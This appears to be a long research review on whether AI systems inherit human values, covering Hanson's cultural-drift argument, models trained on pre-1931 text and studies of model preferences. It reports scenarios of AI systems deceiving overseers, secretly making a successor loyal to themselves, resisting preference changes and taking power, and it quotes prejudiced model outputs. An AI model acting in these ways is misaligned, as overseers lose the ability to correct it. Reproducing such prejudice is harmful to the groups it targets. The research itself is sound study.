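AI systems could drift as well. Hanson told Ivan that an AI system will get its key norms from culture, as a person does. Because companies can make more AI systems cheaply, he expects their numbers to grow until their wages barely cover the cost of running them. Systems that earn less than that would quickly disappear, which would restore strong selection. But AI systems might be no more varied than people, their surroundings would probably change even faster, and they might inherit the modern taste for changing culture on purpose.

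In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* (2026), Hanson is a bit more hopeful. Most people oppose giving capitalism more control over human life, but they seem to mind less when it governs AI systems. Competition for profit could then make AI cultures more adaptive. Hanson thinks this could be prevented if people love AI systems so much that they give them rights that shield them from the market, or fear them so much that they pass laws that tie them to human culture. In the second case, as he told Ivan, AI culture would decline along with ours.

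The proposal conflicts with the first half of his argument, in which AI systems take on human traits because they work for and alongside people. A purchasing agent that deals mostly with other companies' agents gains little from a sense of humour. If competition can freely reshape the agent's culture, that humour will survive only if it isn't much of a disadvantage. One reader of *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to exclude people. Another pointed out that traits which earn money for an AI system's owner needn't help human culture or human reproduction.

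For now, people do most of the selecting among AI systems. A commenter on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* quotes Maarten Boudry, who compares AI systems to dogs. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce and have mostly favoured friendly ones, and developers, customers and regulators select AI systems in much the same way. The comparison supports Hanson's optimism about the near term, but it doesn't support letting AI cultures evolve on their own, which would be more like letting the dogs go feral.

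Hanson expects some human traits to survive in AI systems, just as many old choices, such as where cities stand and which languages people use, have persisted because everyone has built around them. This is plausible for conventions that nobody can profitably abandon alone, such as a common language, since a company that dropped it would lose its trading partners. Honesty with human customers doesn't have the same protection, because a company whose agents abandoned it might well profit.

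### From filling a role to sharing a value

Hanson says that people who fear AI are "othering" it, treating it as a hostile out-group because it is different. He returned to the theme in September 2026 in a post called *Don't Other AIs*. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), takes the accusation seriously but thinks that some differences justify fear. For example, if Bob likes murdering people, it is reasonable to worry about him getting power. Whether AI systems deserve such worry depends on what they would do.

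Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that developers will train AI systems to fit the human economy to the claim that the systems will have values relevantly like ours. An AI bookkeeper's clients, for example, want accurate accounts and discretion, and they will drop a product that they catch cheating. This rewards honest accounts only where clients can check them. Otherwise, a bookkeeper that cares about honesty earns the same as one that cares only about keeping the contract. The market therefore gives strong grounds for expecting an AI system to express a value by default, but much weaker grounds for expecting it to act on that value when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

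Hanson's comparison with children doesn't close this gap. Children also learn partly by acting the part, but they have drives of their own, as Byrnes argued in response to Viteri. A child who shares her toys because her mother insists may come to enjoy sharing, since she already likes company and approval. Experiments are needed to find out whether an AI system has anything in it that would lead it from acting as if it cares to caring.

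Carlsmith also objects that Hanson assumes legal and social incentives will still work when AI systems have most of the hard power. Hanson expects these incentives to keep AI systems from killing or robbing people, just as they keep people from doing so. But a court order matters because somebody will enforce it. If AI systems run the police, the banks and the armed forces, people's property is safe only while those systems have some reason to protect it.

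A commenter on Carlsmith's essay supported Hanson by arguing that clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else but don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as one group. The commenter added that AI systems may be just as divided, and that a system plotting a takeover risks exposure every time it recruits an accomplice. Another commenter replied that, unless many of the systems were reliably aligned, the outcome for people could be the same as in a coordinated takeover. That reply seems logically right to me, because people could lose their land and savings in a contest between rival AI systems even if none of the rivals had conspired against them.

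### How far biology holds human values in place

Hanson's charge that critics hold AI systems to a stricter standard than their own grandchildren assumes that grandchildren could change as much as AI systems could. Two people in Lantz's account doubt this. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggested that people have changed their means while keeping some core values, such as happiness, and that their biology may limit how much they can change. Mowshowitz said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, and attributed this to how physical human beings work.

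Hanson answers that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that the main lesson of anthropology is how malleable people are. He lists changes that many ancient people would have hated, including the neglect of their gods, their family lines and their elders.

A simple model shows why such a list can't settle the matter. Suppose each generation's values move a random step of typical size 1. If nothing pulls them back, their typical distance from the starting point is the square root of the number of generations, which is 10 after 100 generations and 100 after 10,000. If instead biology pulls each generation a tenth of the way back to the starting point before it takes its step, the typical distance never exceeds about 2.3. After two generations the distances are almost the same, at 1.4 without the pull and 1.3 with it. Values change a lot in both cases, but the typical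 distance keeps growing only when nothing pulls them back.

Each side is probably right about different values. Attitudes to gods, rank and marriage have changed a lot, while attachment to one's children and dislike of pain have stayed common across very different societies. An AI system's values are held near human ones by its training text, its customers and its developers' corrections, all of which can change within a few years. Hanson could reply that technology may free people from their biology too. He expects even digital copies of human brains to go on evolving. That would make future people less predictable without making AI systems more predictable.

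### Reasons to accept the change

Even if AI systems are descendants in Hanson's sense, it doesn't follow that anyone should care about them. Readers of *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* made this objection, and a reply to his 2012 comment argued that someone can call a computer virus or a nuclear weapon design our child without giving us any reason to treat it like one. Hanson's list of what makes a descendant worth indulging supports much of this objection, because it ranks descendants by their features. One of those features is doing little harm to other descendants, so an AI lineage that pushed human great-grandchildren aside would fail that test, however many human traits it carried.

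Hanson also argues that creatures loyal to their lineage will outlast creatures loyal to their present form. That may be a good prediction, but it is a reason to change only for someone who already cares more about her lineage lasting than about it keeping her values.

Hanson's appeal to history has a similar weakness. He points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values, and even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be. He proposes asking instead whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad they hadn't fixed our values. If Aristotle could have been persuaded by the case against slavery, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasons had much to do with how values changed. If he is right, the Greeks might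 be horrified by us even after full reflection, and their example is a reason to expect the same horror at our own successors rather than to welcome them.

Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates the horror. But he accepts that if human values would also drift until the future was worthless by our standards, anyone who wants to control AI values for that reason has the same reason to control future people's values, and most people recoil from doing that. One way to ease the conflict is to care about how values change as well as where they end up. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, wants AI systems that, once aligned and well tested, sometimes revise their priorities because of moral arguments. Aristotle might have accepted change of that kind, but he would have had much less reason to accept a change that spread because it cut costs.

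### A great-grandchild and an AI system

Open inquiry is the value Hanson most wants to save. Suppose your great-grandchild joins a strict sect and decides that people shouldn't read books that challenge its teachings. Suppose also that an AI system running a public library comes to the same view, because the library's funders complain less when it hides such books. Both learned to value inquiry from people and dropped it under social pressure.

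Readers would lose as much freedom of inquiry if the sect took over the world as if the AI system did. Shared DNA doesn't explain why the cases feel different, either. A great-grandchild carries about an eighth of your genes, but you would probably feel the same about an adopted one.

You can infer more about the rest of your great-grandchild's character than about the rest of the AI system's. She almost certainly still feels pain, wants friends and would grieve for her children, because she has a human body and brain. If the AI system has dropped one value that its funders found inconvenient, you have some reason to suspect that it would drop others, and you would have to test it to find out. Her life can also go well or badly for her, whatever she thinks of books, and nobody knows whether that is true of the AI system. Hanson told Grace that customers who cared would pay for AI systems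 with experiences, but customers can only check whether a system seems to have them.

She is also only one person, who will grow old and may change her mind, while the library's system could be running in ten thousand libraries by next month. But the system's developer can retrain it or switch it off, which nobody is allowed to do to her. While the developer keeps that control, the system's change of values is easier to reverse than hers.

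Most of these differences could shrink. If your great-grandchild were a heavily edited digital copy of a human mind, you could no longer assume that she would grieve or need friends, and she too could run in ten thousand places at once. If years of testing showed that the library's system kept its other values under pressure, you might trust it more than you trusted her.

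## Models trained on restricted bodies of text

If AI systems take their values from human writing, models trained on different writing should end up with different values. Researchers can test this by training models that differ only in their pretraining text. Any difference between the models that is too large to be chance is then due to the text.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford point out in *Introducing talkie* (2026) that commercial models all learned from the web, either directly or through text that other web-trained models wrote. This makes it hard to tell which of their traits come from human culture in general and which come from the web. Some researchers have responded by training models only on old books and newspapers. Others keep the web text but add or remove a single theme.

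### Models with a historical cutoff

Levine and colleagues trained a model called talkie on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. They also trained a twin on modern web text, using the same design and amount of computing. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, whose training text stops just before the First World War. Ranke-4B, built by a team of economic historians, comes in versions with different cutoff dates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes three much smaller models trained on old Polish print, mostly periodicals.

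| Model | Parameters | Training text | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, by version |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 47, 107 and 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens of Polish | 1918 |

The developers mostly tested knowledge and style. Levine and colleagues measured the probability talkie assigned to nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events, and it was lower for events after the model's training cutoff. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,344 events, along with general tests of reasoning. Kocur measured vocabulary and spelling, and asked the largest Polish model to finish sentences about events after 1918. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown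 prince.

These results show that restricting a model's training text restricts what it knows. They provide little evidence about attitudes, which differed among people living in the same year. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the values of its sources and may offend users, but they don't measure those values. Luo and colleagues describe Ranke-4B's data and cutoffs but don't measure its values either. A family of models like Ranke-4B would suit a study of attitudes well, because researchers could ask models with different cutoffs the same moral question.

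### Moral verdicts from talkie and GPT-5.5

On contested moral questions, talkie usually gives the opposite answer to a current commercial model. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared talkie with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They turned twelve old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a wife who takes paid work even though her husband earns enough for both. Each model completed every sentence 25 times, and the researchers generally used its most common verdict.

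The two models disagreed on ten of the twelve. Talkie's completions described the death penalty for murder as "justifiable". Some described spanking a misbehaving child the same way, but others opposed it. Talkie's completions also described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful", on the grounds that "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

In a preregistered experiment, Yakura and colleagues had 240 adults in the United States and Britain talk to one of the models and try to predict its verdicts. Participants who talked to talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Among those who talked to GPT-5.5, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. With 240 participants, this is a fairly solid finding about the people in the study, but the comparison of the models is still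 based on twelve sentences.

Those sentences exaggerate how much the models differ on morality as a whole. Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose disputed topics, taking four of the twelve from a list of questions on which American opinion had changed most since the 1970s. They also had to push GPT-5.5 to take sides, because 94 of its first 300 answers commented on the question instead of judging the practice.

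The models also differ in much more than their pretraining text. GPT-5.5 is far more capable, and OpenAI trained it heavily after pretraining, so its approval of working wives could come from OpenAI's choices rather than the web. Talkie's web-trained twin would be a much better comparison, and Yakura and colleagues recommend it for future work.

The evidence that talkie's verdicts match the public opinion of its own time is weaker than the evidence that they differ from today's. Eight of the sentences came from early Gallup polls, and talkie's verdicts matched the majority's on five. Coin tosses would match at least five of the eight about 36% of the time. The polls are an imperfect check, since the earliest dates from the mid-1930s and others from the 1960s, but they give little reason to treat talkie as a stand-in for the public of 1930.

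Participants also noticed that talkie endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups harshly. It may have learned this from its sources, since many writers of the period did the same. This may also be because talkie is a fairly small model and doesn't consistently apply general principles to particular cases.

### Prejudice in the Polish models

Kocur prompted the two larger Polish models with "Kwestya żydowska w Galicyi" ("The Jewish question in Galicia"), in the spelling of the time. Galicia was then an Austrian province. Both models continued the phrase as a newspaper column. The 107-million-parameter model wrote about a stock figure of the period's antisemitism, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The 349-million-parameter model imitated a population study and made up the numbers. It put 700,000 foreign Jews in Galicia but,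 a few lines later, only 82,000 Jews in the whole province.

In one sample, the larger model continued the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that" with a birth notice, an exhibition and a millers' rally, and did not mention Jews. Kocur also had the model continue 2,577 neutral passages, and 320 of the continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. He read 32 of those and judged three to be prejudiced. If the same share of all 320 is prejudiced, that is about 1% of the 2,577 continuations, though three cases are far too few for a reliable estimate. Five modern language models judged nearly the same set and disagreed widely, rating between 6% and 40% of it as prejudiced.

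The models can reproduce the prejudice of their sources, and they occasionally do so unprompted. A good predictor of such text should do this, since newspaper columns under a headline about "the Jewish question" were often hostile, while birth notices rarely were. Kocur's evidence on prejudice comes only from the historical models, so it doesn't show how differently a modern Polish model would continue the same phrase.

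### Imitating the past and learning from it

A modern model can also write like someone from the past when asked, so a convincing period voice is weak evidence about where a model's views came from. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, *Chronologic*, to measure how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Its 866 questions are drawn from 187 texts, and each question specifies who is supposed to be answering. One asks how an Indian nationalist historian in 1922 would have described Thomas Macaulay's role in bringing Western education to India. The genuine answer gives Indians much of the credit, while one of the wrong answers, from an 1882 colonial government report, credits Macaulay.

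When Underwood and colleagues could inspect a model's probabilities, they checked whether it gave the genuine answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. On questions that call for a passage from a particular viewpoint, talkie's base model ranked a genuine answer first 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for its web-trained twin. The two models share a design and a computing budget, so the difference must come mostly from their training data. But the test measures style as well as viewpoint, because talkie also gives old-fashioned wording a higher probability. Underwood and colleagues note that style can decide the result when answers are long.

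The ranking reverses when models write their own answers. On the questions that required writing in a particular voice, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4 and the chat version of talkie scored 32.9, on a scale where genuine answers average 90. GPT-6 Astra can voice a colonial official's views on request, but this doesn't show that it holds them. It and other recent models also tend to caricature the period, for example by making female characters too pious.

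In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had GPT-4o continue passages from books published from 1905 to 1914. A program trained to date prose placed most of the results in the twenty-first century, even when the prompt included twenty examples. But the program could barely distinguish genuine passages from the output of GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914.

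The same researchers found that attitudes are much harder to check than style. They asked three experts whether models' answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. The experts agreed 79% of the time, compared with about 54% expected by chance, and found the task difficult. One problem was deciding "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Since specialists struggle with this judgment, automatic scores for period attitudes may also be unreliable.

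### What print leaves out and what later training adds

A model can inherit only what is in its training text, and old print leaves most people out. Books make up more than 99% of TypewriterLM's text, nearly all of them from Harvard's library. Four fifths of the Polish text comes from a single digitising institution. Yakura and colleagues warn that surviving print over-represents literate and well-connected people. For the same reason, Underwood and colleagues say that a model said to represent a random sample of people from the streets of 1850 would need a very different benchmark from theirs.

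Some behavioural scientists hope that models trained on historical text will reproduce the shared mentality of its writers. Underwood and colleagues caution that a model of texts may not be a model of their writers' minds. An editor in 1910 printed what he thought his readers would accept, and a wife who wanted a job might have told her sister but not a publisher. This is a serious problem for historians, but for the study of AI systems it mainly changes what "human values" can mean, because a model trained on text learns the values people were willing and able to put in print.

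Text from after the cutoff also gets into the training data, through wrongly dated books and later editors' footnotes. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Kocur estimates that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the Polish text is known to date from after the cutoff. Leakage on this scale matters more for facts than for attitudes. A model can learn that the United Nations exists from a handful of pages. But if 70% of the period text on some question supports a view, and an extra 0.38% leaks in, all of it opposed, the overall share in support falls by less than half a percentage point. Leaked pages could have more effect on answers to a question in modern wording, because the wording could lead a model to draw on those pages in particular.

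Post-training is a bigger threat to a historical model's attitudes. Levine and colleagues began well by training talkie, a model of 1930, on question-and-answer pairs made from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a current Anthropic model, to judge talkie's answers, and finally trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version wrote in listicles after this process. If training with a modern judge can change a historical model's style in this way, it might also give the model some of the judge's opinions.

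Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring every answer in TypewriterLM's tuning data to use only words from a passage written before 1913, plus common function words such as "the". Modern models still had some influence, because Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions and language models selected which answers to keep. The extent of the problem is unclear for talkie's moral verdicts, because Yakura and colleagues describe the version they used as instruction-tuned in one place and not instruction-tuned in another.

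All these models are also weak by current standards. On an easy multiple-choice science test, TypewriterLM's base model gets 43% right and talkie's 56%, while a modern base model with only 4 billion parameters gets 77%. When Yakura and colleagues asked talkie to give its reason after the word "because", it tended to repeat its verdict. A verdict from such a model may be a common phrase of the period with no stable attitude behind it.

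### Changing one theme in the training text

A historical model differs from a modern one in the topics, spelling and scan quality of its training text, as well as in its values. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) avoided these other differences in *Alignment Pretraining* by changing only what the training text says about AI. They asked whether stories and papers about misbehaving AI systems lead a model to misbehave when it takes the role of an AI assistant. Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues aims its developers didn't intend, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

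The researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters each, on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of selected material. One model got ordinary text. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI or villainous non-human minds such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the total, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The remaining two got ordinary text with about 1% new documents mixed in, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Six language models wrote these documents, which ranged from news articles to film plots.

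The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad course of action. In one, the model has to design its own successor, and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. The new documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers kept the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, free of matching documents, to see whether any effect would spread. These are the shares of bad choices before post-training:

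| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples have a large effect, and the model can't just have memorised answers, since the effect is just as strong on questions without matching documents. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. Tice and colleagues presented the two options in both orders, so a model that ignored their content would choose the bad one half the time, and both 45% and 51% are close to that. The six-point gap could also be chance, because the error margins cover only different wordings of the prompt, not repeated training runs. Removing text about AI gives better evidence of harm, since it lowered the share of bad choices by 14 points on one set of questions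 and 18 on the other.

The result complicates the argument that human text transmits human values. Ordinary web text contains a lot of writing in praise of honesty, yet the model trained on it chose the bad action almost as often as the good one when it answered as an AI assistant. A relatively small amount of text about honest AI systems had a much larger effect. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that a model learns many characters and that its behavior depends on which one it takes on. It suggests that a model might learn human virtues thoroughly and still not apply them to the character of an AI. However, the choices had no consequences for the model, so the test measures only the values expressed in its default answers.

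Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, and the models lost at most four percentage points on standard tests of ability. A developer could therefore try this on an existing base model.

Much of the difference remained after post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, including about 176,000 examples on safety. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on examples of well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. That gap of 25 percentage points was down from 36 before post-training. Similarly, reward models keep some of their base model's leanings. But the safety examples mostly concerned users' requests for dangerous or offensive material, so training against deception and power-seeking might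 have narrowed the gap further.

The model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up making bad choices less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. They also found that other ways of adding such documents left the model worse after post-training. A theme in the pretraining text can therefore affect the finished model without making it behave more like the text describes.

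## Surveys of the opinions and preferences that models express

Researchers can rarely choose what a commercial model is trained on, but they can ask the finished model questions from opinion polls and see which people's answers it matches. This method works on any model and costs little. It mostly measures attitudes, though some researchers use it to look for values.

### Comparing a model's answers with people's

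In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans. They gave each question to nine models and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each answer's letter as the next token. They set refusals aside and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%, so that they could compare each model's spread of answers with the spread among people.

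Their measure of distance is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one spread into the other, multiplied by how many steps along the scale they would move. Suppose a pollster asks people how much they worry about crime. The percentages here are invented:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | | |
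| Model A | 10 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Model C | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Model D | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

Changing the people's answers to match Model A's means moving 30% of them one step, so the distance is 0.3. Matching Model B's means moving the same 30% three steps, so the distance is 0.9. Researchers divide the distance by the largest possible distance, which is 3 here, and subtract the result from 1 to get a similarity score between 0 and 1. They then average the score over all the questions.

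Model C always gives the most common human answer but scores worst. Model D's answers might not depend on the question at all, yet it scores higher than Model B. A model can therefore score well just by spreading its answers evenly.

### Whose views the first studies found

Santurkar and colleagues found that base models' answers were closest to those of Americans who were moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Catholic. The answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. The differences between groups were fairly small. For example, text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 for similarity to liberals and 0.66 for similarity to very conservative people.

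That model was also further from the public as a whole than OpenAI's base models were. Like Model C, it usually put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. OpenAI's small base model ada scored higher than any other model with every political and income group, possibly for the same reason that Model D scored well. When the researchers told models to answer as a member of a particular group, most moved closer to that group, but ada was the exception.

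The groups whose opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's post-trained models resemble the workers OpenAI had reported hiring to judge answers, many of whom were young and had degrees. Almost none of the workers were over 65, and the models represented people over 65 poorly. But the base models did too, so the choice of workers can't fully explain this.

*Which Humans?*, by Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), extended the comparison to 65 nations. They used 94,278 people's answers to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, family, trust and politics, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question from one of OpenAI's GPT models. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Among the 49 nations with data on cultural distance from the United States, the more distant ones tended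 to give answers less similar to the model's, with a correlation of −0.70 between distance and similarity.

Atari and colleagues think the most likely cause is the training text, since nearly half the world's people aren't online and English dominates the web. But they had answers from only one model, so they couldn't separate the effect of the text from that of OpenAI's later training. They also found that on some dimensions the model was unlike any nation. *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (Chu, Andreas and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence that text can shape survey answers. After further training on particular news sources, the models could help predict the answers of those sources' audiences.

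### Later models, other languages and assigned countries

Later studies differ on how much naming a culture in the prompt changes a model's answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of five GPT models whose answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whatever culture the prompt named. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis, describes earlier work in which naming a culture improved the match for over 70% of countries but did not remove the bias. Both can be true, because when a prompt names Egypt, a model's answers can move towards Egypt's and still be closer to Sweden's.

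Other models' answers seem more middling than Western. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers with human data on six cultural dimensions. The models' answers for every country clustered near the middle of nearly every scale, while the human data varied far more between countries. Prompting in a country's own language usually improved the match.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models from five developers to answer as people from 15 countries. With an instruction taken from earlier research, the average distance between a model's answers and a country's was about six times the average distance between two countries' answers. An automatically optimised prompt reduced the ratio to about two. Germans' answers would have been a better guide to Nigerians' views than the answers of any of these models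 when asked to respond as a Nigerian.

Language affects models' answers even when the prompt doesn't mention a country. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave eight models the same 18 dilemmas in a second language, English. The average profile of choices moved by about 0.20, and between two and six verdicts flipped, but the relations between the models stayed the same.

The Western lean is therefore well supported for older GPT models. These studies don't establish that it persists in the models companies sell now, or that it takes the same form in models from different developers.

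### Choices between outcomes

An opinion poll can show that a model gives liberal answers without showing whether its answers are consistent with each other. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' choices form a consistent ranking. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty, and Japan granting citizenship to some AI systems. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the options.

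From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that represents how strongly the model favours it. In their method, the utility of an outcome x varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), following a bell curve. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1.2 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, the expression in brackets equals 1, and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the means and variances that best reproduce all the choices.

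A utility function will fit a model's choices badly if they contradict one another. If a model chose by coin toss, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which it chose x over y, y over z and z over x. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles less than 1% of the time for the largest models. The fit also improved with scale, and larger models valued gambles closer to the average value of their prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

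Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". The coherence looks real to me, but a model could show it without caring about anything. A model that only predicted which option a sensible person would choose would also be coherent, and would become more so as its predictions improved.

The models expressed some preferences that few people would endorse. To compare lives, the researchers fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the utility of saving N people from each group, then calculated how many people from one group the model treated as equal to one person from another. By this measure, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christian lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to having their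 preferences changed in future, but also more opposed to gaining power by coercion.

A mild preference for Japanese lives can produce a ratio of ten to one, even though that ratio sounds like contempt for Americans. Suppose that a is 0.2 for both nationalities and b is 0.46 higher for Japanese lives. Ten American lives then equal one Japanese life, because 0.2 × ln 10 is about 0.46. If both variances are 0.5, as before, the model would save the Japanese group only about 68% of the time when the groups were the same size. These figures are invented, but they show that the ratio depends on both how much the model favours one nationality and how little it responds to the number of lives.

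### Whether these preferences were inherited

More capable models had more similar utilities, even across developers. Most models also clustered together on 150 US policy proposals, which fits earlier reports that they lean left. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data causes the convergence. However, all the models they list are chat models, so similar post-training could explain it equally well. Developers want their assistants to behave in similar ways, and some train on the outputs of other companies' models. The gap that Santurkar and colleagues found between base and post-trained models also suggests that post-training affects political answers.

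GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities is hard to explain as simple copying of its training data. Americans wrote a large share of the English text on the web, and people usually favour their compatriots, so copying should put American lives near the top. Post-training against prejudice might have overshot, teaching GPT-4o to favour groups that people more often slight. That would fit the ranking of Pakistani lives above American ones better than the ranking of Japanese lives above American ones. *Utility Engineering* doesn't test either explanation.

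In one experiment, Mazeika and colleagues showed how easily later training can change such preferences. They had a large model play groups of American citizens with varied backgrounds and vote on pairs of outcomes, then trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 of these questions. On new questions, the small model's agreement with the majority vote rose from 73% to 91%. A developer could therefore create or remove such a preference with modest training, intentionally or not.

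In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium later ran similar tests and found that only xAI's Grok 4 Fast valued lives roughly equally across race and sex. He believes xAI did this deliberately. If he is right, the other models' rankings partly reflect what their developers chose to correct. The preference for AI wellbeing may have a different source, since Tice and colleagues found that what the training text says about AI strongly affects how a model answers as an AI.

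### Wording, order and the missing neutral option

Khan and colleagues argue that many survey results come from the design of the test. They gave five models 180 opinion questions and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of the answer's text. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between real countries. A researcher who compares a model with France and Japan could therefore get a different result just by listing "strongly disagree" before "strongly agree".

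The researchers found similar instability in a task closer to real work. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters into pairs expressing opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and models then judged the letters. When the models had to give reasons before rating, their preferences between long-term and short-term outlooks changed greatly, but their preferences about hierarchy hardly changed. Casting the models as career coaches instead of hiring managers also changed some of their preferences.

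GPT-4o again ranked nationalities when it had to favour one country's lives over another's. When the scale included "No preference", it chose that option for every pair of the 11 countries.

Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They varied the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels of the questions they gave GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and also placed the questions after long passages of computer code. The rankings remained highly correlated. But the outcomes in their main set range from a kayak to an asteroid strike, and a model that ranks such different outcomes consistently can produce a high correlation even if its small preferences between nationalities are unstable. All these checks also forced a choice, so they don't address the objection about the neutral option.

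Their reply on option order is better. Offered a car or $3,000, GPT-4o chose "A" whichever option came first. At $10,000 it always took the money, and at $1,000 it always took the car. They infer that models answer "A" every time to express indifference, and that averaging over both orders correctly records this as an even split. The example supports them, because changing the sum changed the choice in a sensible direction. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* warns, however, that an even split can't by itself distinguish real indifference from a fixed habit of choosing one position. Researchers need to vary the value of the options as well as their order.

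Models can have these habits and still have orderly preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models were consistent about economic content, much like textbook rational agents. But their choices also depended on where an option appeared, and adding a third option that was worse than one of the original two changed the relative odds of choosing those two.

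GPT-4o doesn't express the ranking when it can answer "No preference", so the ranking may be no more than a tie-breaker. I think these neutral answers are important evidence, though a defender of forced choices can argue that "No preference" might just be the polite answer. Most people would say that all lives are equal, and some would still favour their own nationality in a crisis. Forced choices are also worth studying because an AI system that distributes scarce medicine can't always answer "No preference".

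The Center for AI Safety, where most of the *Utility Engineering* researchers work, now applies the method to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, among others. For its *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, the center asks models to choose between famous people, companies or countries. It presents each pair in both orders and asks for a brief reason, but it still offers no neutral answer and discards refusals. If a model refused 90% of the comparisons, its ranking would be based only on the other 10%.

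### Whether models work harder for what they choose

People who care about an outcome will often work for it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models do the same. They repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven recent models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then told each model that it was in a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high, such as saving lives in a country it favoured, and others low.

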